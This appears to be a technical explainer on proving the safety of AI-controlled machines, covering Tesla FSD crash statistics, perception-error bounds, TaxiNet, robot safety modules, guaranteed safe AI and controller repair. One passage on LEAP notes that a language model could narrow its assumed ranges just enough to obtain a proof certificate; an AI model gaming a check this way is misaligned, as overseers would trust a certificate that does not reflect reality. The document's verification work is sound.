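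That comparison is the core of Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence the company published in September and described as part of the basis for the Dutch approval. The table gives major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
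|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial road | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Urban collector road | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Local road | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Compared with North American drivers, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the road, which is a large difference but well short of sevenfold. Compared with European drivers, it had no advantage on highways and almost none on local roads. European roads are safer, so this comparison sets a stricter standard, and Tesla presents the result as a sign that FSD performs comparably even then. Neither comparison shows how FSD performs in Europe.

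Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarest. If manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as FSD, their overall rate of major collisions would have been about 22% lower, even if they drove no better. Tesla avoids this distortion by comparing each type of road separately, but acknowledges that it could not do the same for weather, traffic or time of day. Newer cars may also explain part of the difference, because the FSD figures include only cars with a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer.

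It is easy to pick a favourable number from the same data. On local roads, cars using FSD had 0.24 major collisions per million miles in the first quarter of 2025, less than 25% of the manual rate. In October they had 1.16, more than the manual rate of 1.03. Both figures are based on a handful of collisions, and Tesla warns against reading much into single quarters. The choice of outcome also matters. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that, over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, the reduction was 80% for crashes with any reported injury but 55% for crashes reported to the police.

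Tesla's engineers had also driven FSD for 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that such collisions happen less than 3.8 times per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in Europe have between 0.12 and 0.62 major collisions per million miles, so the test was too short to show that FSD was as safe.

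The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that the disputed statistics "played no part" in RDW's assessment, which relied on 18 months of its own testing (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW says it tested for 3,000 hours on closed tracks and over roughly 1.8 million kilometres of public road in Europe. It also used some data from Tesla (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The 1.8 million kilometres are 0.4% of the distance needed to bound the rate of deaths by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but on a test track, testers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them.

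Outsiders cannot judge how good these tests were. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW refuses to publish its results or explain how it measured safety, citing trade secrets. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of RDW's data, says they show a smaller benefit than the data Tesla publishes on its website.

European driving since the approval is more informative. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives Tesla's figures for five countries from April to August. There were 12 collisions with FSD and 627 in manually driven Teslas, which Tesla says is a collision rate 4.1 times lower with FSD. With only 12 FSD collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8 by chance alone. Even 2.3 would be a real improvement if drivers used FSD in the same conditions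 as they drove manually. But the figures measure the software and an attentive driver together, so they cannot show how the software would do alone. Tesla itself partly credits its low collision rates to the driver's ability to take over.

In November, RDW approved an update that lets FSD exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Driving more slowly probably makes the system safer, but the collision figures from April to August all predate the update. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, as early as 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026).

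## Handling cameras, other sensors and very large models

Every proof so far has started from a set of permitted inputs, such as gaps between 1 and 2 metres. Now suppose the robot that rolls towards a wall has a camera instead of a distance sensor. Its network receives thousands of brightness values, and a proof has to cover every combination that the camera could produce. Nobody can write that set down. For an aircraft that steers by camera, it would mean defining all the images that look like a runway, as Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Allowing all possible images doesn't help, because if any image can appear at any distance, the robot can't use the image to judge how far away the wall is.

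Networks that process images also tend to be far larger than the controllers closed-loop tools can handle. Researchers therefore replace the camera, and often the network behind it, with something simpler and prove that the system is safe with the replacement.

### Bounding the perception error

The simplest replacement is a bound. Suppose one network estimates the gap from the image, a small controller turns the estimate into a speed, and the estimate is never wrong by more than ε metres. The images then drop out of the proof. If the error at some decision is e, the robot commands a speed of d + e − 0.5, and its next gap is

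d − 0.5 · (d + e − 0.5) = 0.5 · d + 0.25 − 0.5 · e.

Since e is at most ε, a gap of at least 0.5 − ε is always followed by another gap of at least 0.5 − ε. With errors of up to 10 centimetres, the robot never comes closer than 40 centimetres to the wall. As with the faulty distance sensor, an engineer can restore the half-metre minimum by changing the bias, this time to −0.6.

For machines with several state variables, the 2025 method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* does this kind of calculation on a grid of states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives every state x a value V, the smallest safety margin that the machine will reach from there if the errors are as harmful as possible. For a short time step Δ, the rule is roughly

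V(x, t) = min( l(x), smallest V(x′, t + Δ) ),

where l(x) is the present margin and x′ ranges over the states that the permitted errors can lead to. At the time horizon V equals l, and a program works backwards from there. A state is safe if its V is positive. For example, a robot 0.7 metres from the wall has a margin of 0.2 metres now, but with 10-centimetre errors the margin could fall to 0.05 after one decision, so V is at most 0.05.

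Hamilton-Jacobi methods normally assume that the controller knows the true state. The 2025 method avoids this assumption by holding the controller fixed and treating perception, controller and plant as one system. The only unknown inputs to that system are the errors and any outside disturbance.

In its first case study, an aircraft starts on the centre line of a runway, taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the line for 20 seconds. The error bounds come from a network's mistakes on simulated runway images. The aircraft is provably safe if the bounds cover 99.68% of these mistakes. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the same controller is unsafe, but some others are safe. Each calculation took at most two seconds, so engineers can try many controllers.

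At one image a second, an error outside the range covered by the proof would occur about every five minutes. One such error would probably not push the aircraft off the runway, because the proof assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. But the proof does not quantify the risk that it would.

The second case study is a rover that drives at night among obstacles. Its position error grows by 10 centimetres in each direction for every second that its headlights are off. The analysis finds the latest moment at which the rover can safely switch them on. It also finds many unsafe states that 10,000 random test runs from each state on the grid had missed. The method's main limitation is the grid. With about 100 points per variable, three variables give a million states, so the method soon reaches the same limit as model checking.

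The error bound still has to be justified. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) derives it from recorded errors. For instance, given 99 recorded errors, a new error from the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. Bounding the errors over a whole run is harder. For 95% confidence over 100 decisions, the simplest method allows each decision a 0.05% chance of exceeding its bound. This takes at least 1,999 recorded runs, and with that minimum, each decision's bound is the largest error recorded for it.

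Geng and colleagues get tighter results by bounding the error separately in different regions of the state space, since the error can vary with the state. A camera may blur at high speed, for example. Suppose the robot's camera is accurate to 2 centimetres within a metre of the wall and to 20 centimetres farther away. With a single bound of 20 centimetres, we can prove only that the robot stays at least 30 centimetres from the wall, whereas using separate bounds raises this to 48 centimetres. In tests on a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, this approach gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

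### TaxiNet and the learned camera

TaxiNet is an experimental network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It reads an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. In most studies an ordinary formula then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ.

According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. An aircraft that is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it steers back by 8.1 degrees.

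Sydney Katz and colleagues verified a small version of this system by replacing the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, each shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The GAN takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. It then generates an image the camera might capture. Feeding the GAN's images into the perception network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

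The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells could lead to which others. An aircraft that starts on the runway and roughly in line with it never leaves the runway. It gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

This proof covers only images that the GAN can generate. These don't include other weather or times of day, and the team also left out the outer fifth of each free number's range because the images there had visible flaws. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel and starts the aircraft 5 metres off the line. After 20 seconds of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft is within 1 metre of the line is below the required 90%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the GAN doesn't generate noisy images. The proof also assumes one decision per second. *Verification of Neural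 Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) removes that assumption.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a GAN's free inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof covers. They instead use a world model, in this case a network that generates the camera's view from the machine's state and physical quantities such as the lighting. A proof over a range of these inputs therefore covers a stated range of conditions.

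The main test is emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle, uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance, and adjusts its brakes 20 times a second for about 12 seconds. The table shows how many of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed each analysis settled. The first row is for the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

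| Replacement for the camera | Method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is real progress. Nearly all the undecided cases in the last row are ones the program had not yet reached, and many of the falsified cases probably start so fast and so close that no controller could stop in time. But there is a trade-off between accuracy and provability. A perception network of the kind used in transformers, with 1.73 million parameters, was wrong by 17 centimetres on average, and the tool verified 10 cases for it in about ten GPU-hours. A simpler network was wrong by 38 centimetres, and the tool verified 120 cases for it.

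The model of the car also rests on a favourable assumption, that the car decelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared without braking. This is more than the lead car decelerates when it brakes in the cruise-control benchmark. The world model was trained on simulated images, with no guarantee that it matches any real camera.

### Proving a claim with a condition

Another approach is to leave the perception network out of the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lets TaxiNet's estimates take any value and works out the conditions they must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. The proof guarantees safety only when the estimates meet those conditions, so someone then has to measure how often they do.

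The condition for the robot is that the camera's error stays within 10 centimetres. If each image has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking this condition, the chance that the robot comes closer than 40 centimetres in 20 decisions is at most 20 · 0.0001, or 0.2%. This bound holds even if the bad images come in clusters.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with the network's measured error rates, so the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation. The researchers ran the full-size TaxiNet, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this in 67.5% of images and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4%. Using these rates, a model checker computed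 the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

The model's weakness is that it treats each error as independent. If a network misreads 10% of images at random, it misreads three in a row once in 1,000 times. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the errors, it may misread all three about as often as it misreads one. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from conditions that never change. They also tried to compute confidence intervals for the result, but could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

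### End-to-end driving and robot foundation models

In end-to-end driving, one large network turns camera images into steering and braking. It may not produce a distance estimate that an engineer could bound, and without one the first and third approaches can't be used. A learned camera could still work in principle, but the emergency-braking study took hundreds of GPU-hours even with one stationary obstacle, no steering and a separate perception network. The safety case for cars on the road therefore rests mainly on tests and collision records like those of Waymo and Tesla.

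Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output movements. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) say verification tools are far from able to handle these models, so they verify a small safety network instead. The large model interprets the scene and sends this network a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with simple sensor readings, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. The safety rules have to hold whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination cannot break them.

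For an indoor robot with an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, a tool certified 91.2% of the module's input range in 45 minutes. Outside the certified part, a runtime monitor replaces unsafe actions. In simulation, the monitor cut collisions from 2.7% of runs to none, but the robot reached its goal in 68% of runs instead of 80%.

In a related test without the overhead view of the room, a physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the monitor, but collided in 28% of runs without it. By the calculation for collision-free records, the true collision rate with the monitor could still be as high as 15%. Certification here is also weaker than a proof, because the tool relies on sampling and aims to show with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe. The wall robot's spike takes up only 0.06% of its starting range, so a range certified this way could still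 contain it.

The design suits rules that simple sensors can check. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot enforce a rule such as "don't put a glass near the edge of a table", because only the large model can recognise the glass.

Published tests of whole vision-language-action models mostly measure whether they finish a task. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three such models on a benchmark of simulated kitchen chores. The best model completed 57% of attempts overall and 32% of attempts at multi-step chores absent from its training. Even a high score would be weak evidence of safety, since a robot can hit someone and still finish the chore.

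### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The closed-loop proofs for the wall robot have the same structure, but the world model for a powerful AI might have to cover a power grid or an economy.

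The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this direction since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

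The programme has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates first on cybersecurity.

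A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate world model. Proponents reply that a model can account for what its builders don't know by allowing for a range of possible behaviour, and that a runtime monitor can flag observations that fall outside that range. The wall robot handles a faulty camera this way. The approach works less well on a street, where a car that allowed for every child who might run out could never drive.

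Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. One suggestion in Ammann's plan is to limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This is sensible for a robot that can safely stand still, but a patient with a serious infection may die without treatment, so an antibiotic controller could do badly and still be no worse than doing nothing. The plan also funds research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks, which implies that this part of the problem is not purely mathematical.

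The objection that the networks are too large has the best answer, which is to check what they produce instead of verifying the networks themselves. An untrusted AI can propose an action or a design together with a certificate, and a small trusted program can check the certificate. Checking a barrier certificate, for example, is usually much easier than finding one. Corsi and colleagues' safety module uses a similar idea.

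However, the checker has to know what is happening around the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby favour simple guards around AI components, but admit that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly perceive other vehicles without using AI itself. For machines with cameras, the guard then has the same problem of large networks. The proposal is therefore more convincing where the relevant facts are easy to measure than for an AI that acts freely in the world.

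### What AI-written proofs change

Language models can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether the author was careful or honest. ARIA's Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to game than a set of tests because it has to cover all cases.

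This makes several jobs that used to need a specialist easier. An AI model could produce the control envelope for a new machine, or a Rocq argument like the one that made the antibiotic study possible, in far less time than a person. Frequent updates also become easier to justify if an AI model can repair the old proof each time. AI doesn't remove the computation needed to bound a large network, but it can write better tools for it, as Vibecheck's second place in the verification competition suggests.

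Fan and colleagues' system, LEAP, shows how far this can go in robotics. Instead of choosing a movement, a language model writes a Lean description of all the movements that would be valid. A separate program then picks one, and a checker tests it before the robot moves. Uncertain quantities enter as ranges. To lift a mug by its rim, for instance, the two fingers must press hard enough that

2 · μ · N ≥ m · g,

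where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force of each finger, m the mug's mass and g gravitational acceleration. If μ is 0.5 and the mass lies between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, the checker uses the heaviest case and requires at least 3.9 newtons.

On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48% of the tasks when it controlled the robot directly and 95% through LEAP with one chance to replan. On another, LEAP carried out only movements whose proofs the Lean kernel had accepted, but it still failed in 26% of attempts. In some of those, it found no valid movement and did nothing. In the others, the proof was correct but the task failed. Fan and colleagues explain that this can happen because a certificate does not cover whether the true scene lies within the assumed ranges, whether the robot follows its commands, or whether objects touch and slip as the equations predict.

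The same gap appears with the wall robot. An AI model could easily prove in Lean that the robot stays at least half a metre from the wall if its sensor is exact. But a one-centimetre sensor error breaks that limit, and someone has to measure the sensor to find the error, because no proof would reveal it.

When proofs are easy to produce, it also matters more who writes the assumptions. If LEAP finds no valid movement, its language model is allowed to gather more evidence or revise its assumed ranges, but not to change the goal. That is a good rule, but the model could still narrow a range just enough to get a certificate. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and the programme is building tools to help people review them. An AI model can also help by looking for forgotten hazards or for a bad system that meets the specification. But checking whether the environment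 model is right requires measurements of the real machine and its surroundings.

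## What to do when the check fails or gives no answer

Trained controllers often fail their first check. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) began with 12 controllers for a standard test problem where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None passed, and on average the verifier could prove for only 56% of the starting range that the car gets out in time. The right response depends on whether the verdict is "falsified" or "unknown".

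### When the verdict is "falsified"

The first step is to replay the counterexample by running the network and the plant's equations from the reported state. Some tools report a violation whenever their over-approximation touches the unsafe region, so a violation that nobody can reproduce counts as "unknown". False alarms were rare in the valley problem, where 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained at least one starting point from which the car actually misses its goal.

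If the violation is real, the engineer has to decide which part is wrong. The table shows different reasons why the robot that rolls towards a wall could fail.

| Counterexample | Part at fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The robot with the narrow spike starts at 1.5005 metres and hits the wall | Network, because a slower command would be safe | Retrain or repair the network |
| The permitted starts include 0.4 metres, which breaks the half-metre limit before the robot moves | Specification, because no network could pass | Exclude starts below 0.5 metres |
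| The model allows 1.5 seconds between decisions, but the real computer never takes more than 0.6 | Environment model | Change the limit to 0.6 seconds, backed by measurements |

The network is at fault only if a better one could have avoided the violation. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop, so if the counterexample starts 40 metres from a stationary obstacle, retraining can't prevent the collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of states where no network could avoid the violation the losing set. The engineer has to either show that the car never enters this set or fit better brakes.

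Changing the environment model is the easiest correction and therefore the most tempting. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, assuming that the pilot pulls up slightly harder changed the result from "falsified" to "verified". Such a change should be backed by evidence of how pilots actually fly.

### Repairing the network

Blocking the last command before a violation is often too late, because an earlier command has already made the violation unavoidable. If a car is going too fast to stop in time, for example, the error was the command to speed up. Retraining can correct that error, but it changes the whole network and may introduce new faults.

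Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, starts at the step where the reachable set touches the unsafe region and searches for another command that would keep the machine safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for commands that keep the machine safe for two steps, and so on. It then changes the controller only in the states that need new commands and resumes the reachability analysis from the first step that the change affects. The method requires a controller that divides the states into finitely many cells and issues one fixed command in each, so that changing the command in one cell leaves the others unchanged.

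Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers that must avoid hitting a car ahead travelling at constant speed. When they supplied the losing set, repair and proof together took about 2 seconds and changed the command in 8% of the cells. Retraining on counterexamples with the same information took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Both methods ended with a proof. Without the losing set, ReachECO needed 19 seconds. Retraining on simulated runs without a verifier never produced a controller that was safe in every test run.

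Mitsch suggests leaving the network unchanged and switching to a safe fallback in the regions where the network is known to be wrong. This requires a tool that lists all the unsafe regions, a task that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) distinguishes from producing a single counterexample.

### When the verdict is "unknown"

An "unknown" result doesn't rule out a real violation, so the engineer should first search for one by simulation. If the search finds none, these are the main options.

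| Response | Cost in time | Cost to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting range | More pieces to check, and many more with each extra state variable | None |
| Use a tighter method, another tool or a longer time limit | More computation, or time to set up the tool | None |
| Retrain or repair the network | Training, then every check and test again | None, but the proof concerns a different network |
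| Shorten the time horizon | Saves time | No guarantee after the new horizon |
| Narrow the operating domain | Saves time | No guarantee outside the new range |

Splitting and tighter methods should come first, because they change neither the claim nor the network. Using more of one can also reduce the need for the other. For the competition's cart on a spring, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach only 12. The time limit may also be too short. By default, α,β-CROWN stops refining bounds after 360 seconds, according to Li and colleagues.

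Repair can help even when nobody knows whether the fault is real. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers steered a simulated car safely in 1,000 test runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Those cells may have had rare faults or only caused false alarms, but the repaired controller is safe in the model either way.

Shortening the horizon is risky because failures can take time to develop. König and colleagues examined six controllers that balance a pole on a cart, all with nearly perfect average scores. All six pass the ten-step check used in earlier studies of such controllers, but at least two can fail before step 200. For one of these two, only 12 of 100 million random starts led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

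### Training on counterexamples

Engineers can also train a controller to be easier to verify. The best-known method uses the same loop that trains barrier certificates, which adds each violation the verifier finds to the training data for the next round.

Adding a single state may not be enough, because training the spiked robot only at 1.5005 metres might remove the fault there and leave one at 1.5004. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) therefore adds 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample. Its loop took two rounds for a line of vehicles, three for a formation of drones and six for a group of small power grids. To save time, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines a quick search for counterexamples with a slower SMT solver, and trains on the results of both.

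By the time a violation occurs, it is too late to act, so König and colleagues trace each violation back to earlier states. Half of the new practice runs start from those states, and the other half start normally so that the controller keeps what it has already learned. In the valley problem, 53 of 60 attempts produced a fully verified controller within five rounds. But the same loop without counterexamples, where all the extra practice started normally, succeeded in 46 of 60. Much of the benefit therefore came from further training, with the verifier used to choose which version to keep.

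Counterexamples helped more with the pole on the cart. Two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them, and the average number of verified steps rose from 64 to at least 93. But the verifier ran out of memory before it could verify any controller for all 200 steps.

The loop may never succeed. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a time limit, after which the attempt counts as a failure.

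### Certified training

A controller trained on counterexamples can be safe and still be hard to verify, because nothing in the loop makes the verifier's bounds tighter. Certified training puts those bounds into the loss. Li and colleagues divide the states into pieces and use

loss = average of max(0, −m) over all pieces,

where m is the guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin in a piece. At zero loss, the bounds prove the claim for every piece.

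For the wall robot, the margin is the next gap minus 0.5 metres. Interval bounds over all starts from 1 to 2 metres show only that the next gap is at least 0.25 metres, so the loss is 0.25. The robot is in fact safe, and the loss arises only because the bounds are loose. Training can remove this loss by slowing the robot to two thirds of its speed. At 2 metres it then commands 1 m/s, and the bound on the next gap rises to 1 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 metres. But the slower robot needs seven decisions instead of four to get from 2 metres to within 0.6 metres of the wall, so it misses the two-second goal.

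Splitting the range at 1.5 metres solves this problem, because the original robot's loss is then already zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this idea in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, splitting the hardest pieces during training. They trained a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must estimate its state from sensor readings. Verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the best earlier controller, which others had trained on counterexamples. The region from which the drone provably reaches its target was also 164 times larger. For the same type of drone, Li and colleagues report a smaller, fivefold speed-up.

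Shi and colleagues warn that training could meet the condition trivially by making that region almost empty, so they add a loss term that rewards a large region. Training can also end with some pieces still undecided, so a verifier has to check the finished controller.

### Training on sets

Ordinary training runs the network on one state at a time. Set-based training uses a small set around each state, such as all distance readings within 10 centimetres, and encloses every command the network could issue for that set. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes the method for networks on their own. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to controllers that learn by trial and error. Their basic loss is

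½ · (c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln D,

where c is the centre of the output set, y the desired output, D the width of the output set, ε the radius of the input set, and η a weight that the engineer chooses. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards small output sets.

For the spiked robot, readings from 1.4 to 1.6 metres lead to commands between 0.9 and 4 m/s. Without the spike, the commands would range from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s. The spike therefore increases the loss, although 1,001 tests at single points missed it.

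This year's closed-loop competition tested how the training method affects verification. Sasaki and colleagues describe two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal area after 6 seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one had ordinary training and the other set-based training. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
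|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, with 640 pieces | 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (assumes continuous control) | No result | 33 s, with 225 pieces |

The team that developed set-based training also develops CORA, which may partly explain CORA's 180-fold gain. But CROWN-Reach comes from a different team and was still six times faster. Wendl and colleagues report that set-based training takes roughly two to five times as long as ordinary training on this task, depending on the variant. The extra time is reasonable if it makes a proof possible, though a single pair of controllers is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

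### A misleading label

The competition also includes two controllers for a double pendulum, a pair of linked rods that the controller has to keep upright. One is labelled "more robust" and the other "less robust", but the results seem to be the opposite of what the labels suggest.

| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range for both angles and both speeds | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
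| Highest permitted start | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Time between decisions | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Time horizon | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| CORA | Unknown | Falsified |
| CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | Verified | Falsified |

The labels don't show which controller is better, because the two were tested against different specifications. From the highest start, the "less robust" controller has 0.7 radians to spare before an angle reaches its limit, while the "more robust" one has 0.2. A rod turning at a constant 1.3 radians per second would cover those distances in 0.54 and 0.15 seconds. The "more robust" controller may well be better, but finding out would require testing both against the same specification.

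### Do verifiable controllers perform worse?

Making a controller safer sometimes makes it worse at its task. One variant of Wendl and colleagues' training produced a drone controller that withstood the largest disturbances but climbed to its target height more slowly. In König and colleagues' experiments, the average score for balancing the pole fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. They suspect the score fell because practice runs ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps, so making the controller safer may not have caused the drop. In their valley problem, the average score rose from 84 to 92.

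Other results are also encouraging. Kresse and colleagues' repairs raised the average reward of their cruise controllers from 2,434 to 3,861. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) found that camera-based controllers trained for verification kept to their lane about as well as ordinary ones. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett trained two controllers for a simulated vehicle, penalizing large reachable-set bounds heavily for one and lightly for the other. The vehicle drove almost identically with both, but the heavy penalty gave much tighter bounds.

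For small machines, then, making a controller verifiable seems to reduce performance only slightly. Having to use a small network may reduce it more. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) shows that bounds get looser as controllers grow. For one motion-planning network with three layers of 256 neurons, the bounds grew without limit even though the simulated paths did not. We can't tell from the simple benchmarks above how much performance a humanoid robot would lose with a network small enough to verify.

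### Shrinking the claim until it passes

The easiest way to get a proof is to claim less, and some tools do this automatically. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a verifier that shrinks the claimed region as it runs to exclude any counterexamples it finds. Shrinking the region is legitimate if someone then compares what remains with the operating domain.

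Even a high coverage percentage can be misleading. An engineer could verify the spiked robot for starting positions from 1 to 1.5 metres and from 1.501 to 2 metres. The proof would cover 99.9% of the original range, but the missing millimetre contains every starting position from which the robot hits the wall.

A reviewer should therefore ask for the claim from before the first run, and for every later change and the reason for it. Odd limits, such as a range with a millimetre missing, are a warning sign. The reviewer can also run simulations from starting states just outside the verified range. If those simulations fail, the engineer has cut out a real violation. If they succeed, the tool may just have been too imprecise, as JuliaReach was for the quadrotor, where two other tools verified the full set of starting states.

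A narrower claim is acceptable if something keeps the system within the conditions it covers. Suppose a lock keeps the wall robot's motor off unless the robot starts between 1 and 1.4 metres from the wall. A proof for that range then covers every run the robot can make. Without the lock, someone could start the robot at 1.5005 metres, which the proof doesn't cover.

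## Making sure the proof applies to the machine that is built

Even a complete proof, with a lock that enforces the starting range, protects only the robot that the equations describe. Suppose the real robot's motor always adds 0.1 m/s towards the wall. From 2 metres, the network commands 1.5 m/s and the robot moves at 1.6. At successive decisions, the gap in metres is

2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45.

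The proof was correct, but it used a wrong model of the robot, and the robot breaks its half-metre limit at the fifth decision. By then the network is commanding it to stop, but it keeps moving at 0.1 m/s and touches the wall after 14 decisions, or 7 seconds.

### Measuring the plant

An engineer can find this fault by recording real runs and comparing each movement with the one the equation predicts. Here the robot ends up 5 centimetres too close every time, which even a cheap distance sensor would show. The engineer then takes the largest difference over many runs, adds a margin for untested conditions, and includes the total in the environment model as an error bound before repeating the proof.

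With a faulty distance sensor, changing the network's bias was enough to restore the half-metre. That doesn't work here. With a bias of −0.6, the network would command a standstill at 0.6 metres, and the robot would creep on from there. A ReLU can't output a negative speed, so no bias helps. The robot needs a brake or a reverse gear. If it can reverse and the network commands d − 0.6, a speed error e between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s makes the next gap

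d − 0.5 · (d − 0.6 + e) = 0.5 · d + 0.3 − 0.5 · e.

This is at least 0.5 whenever d is.

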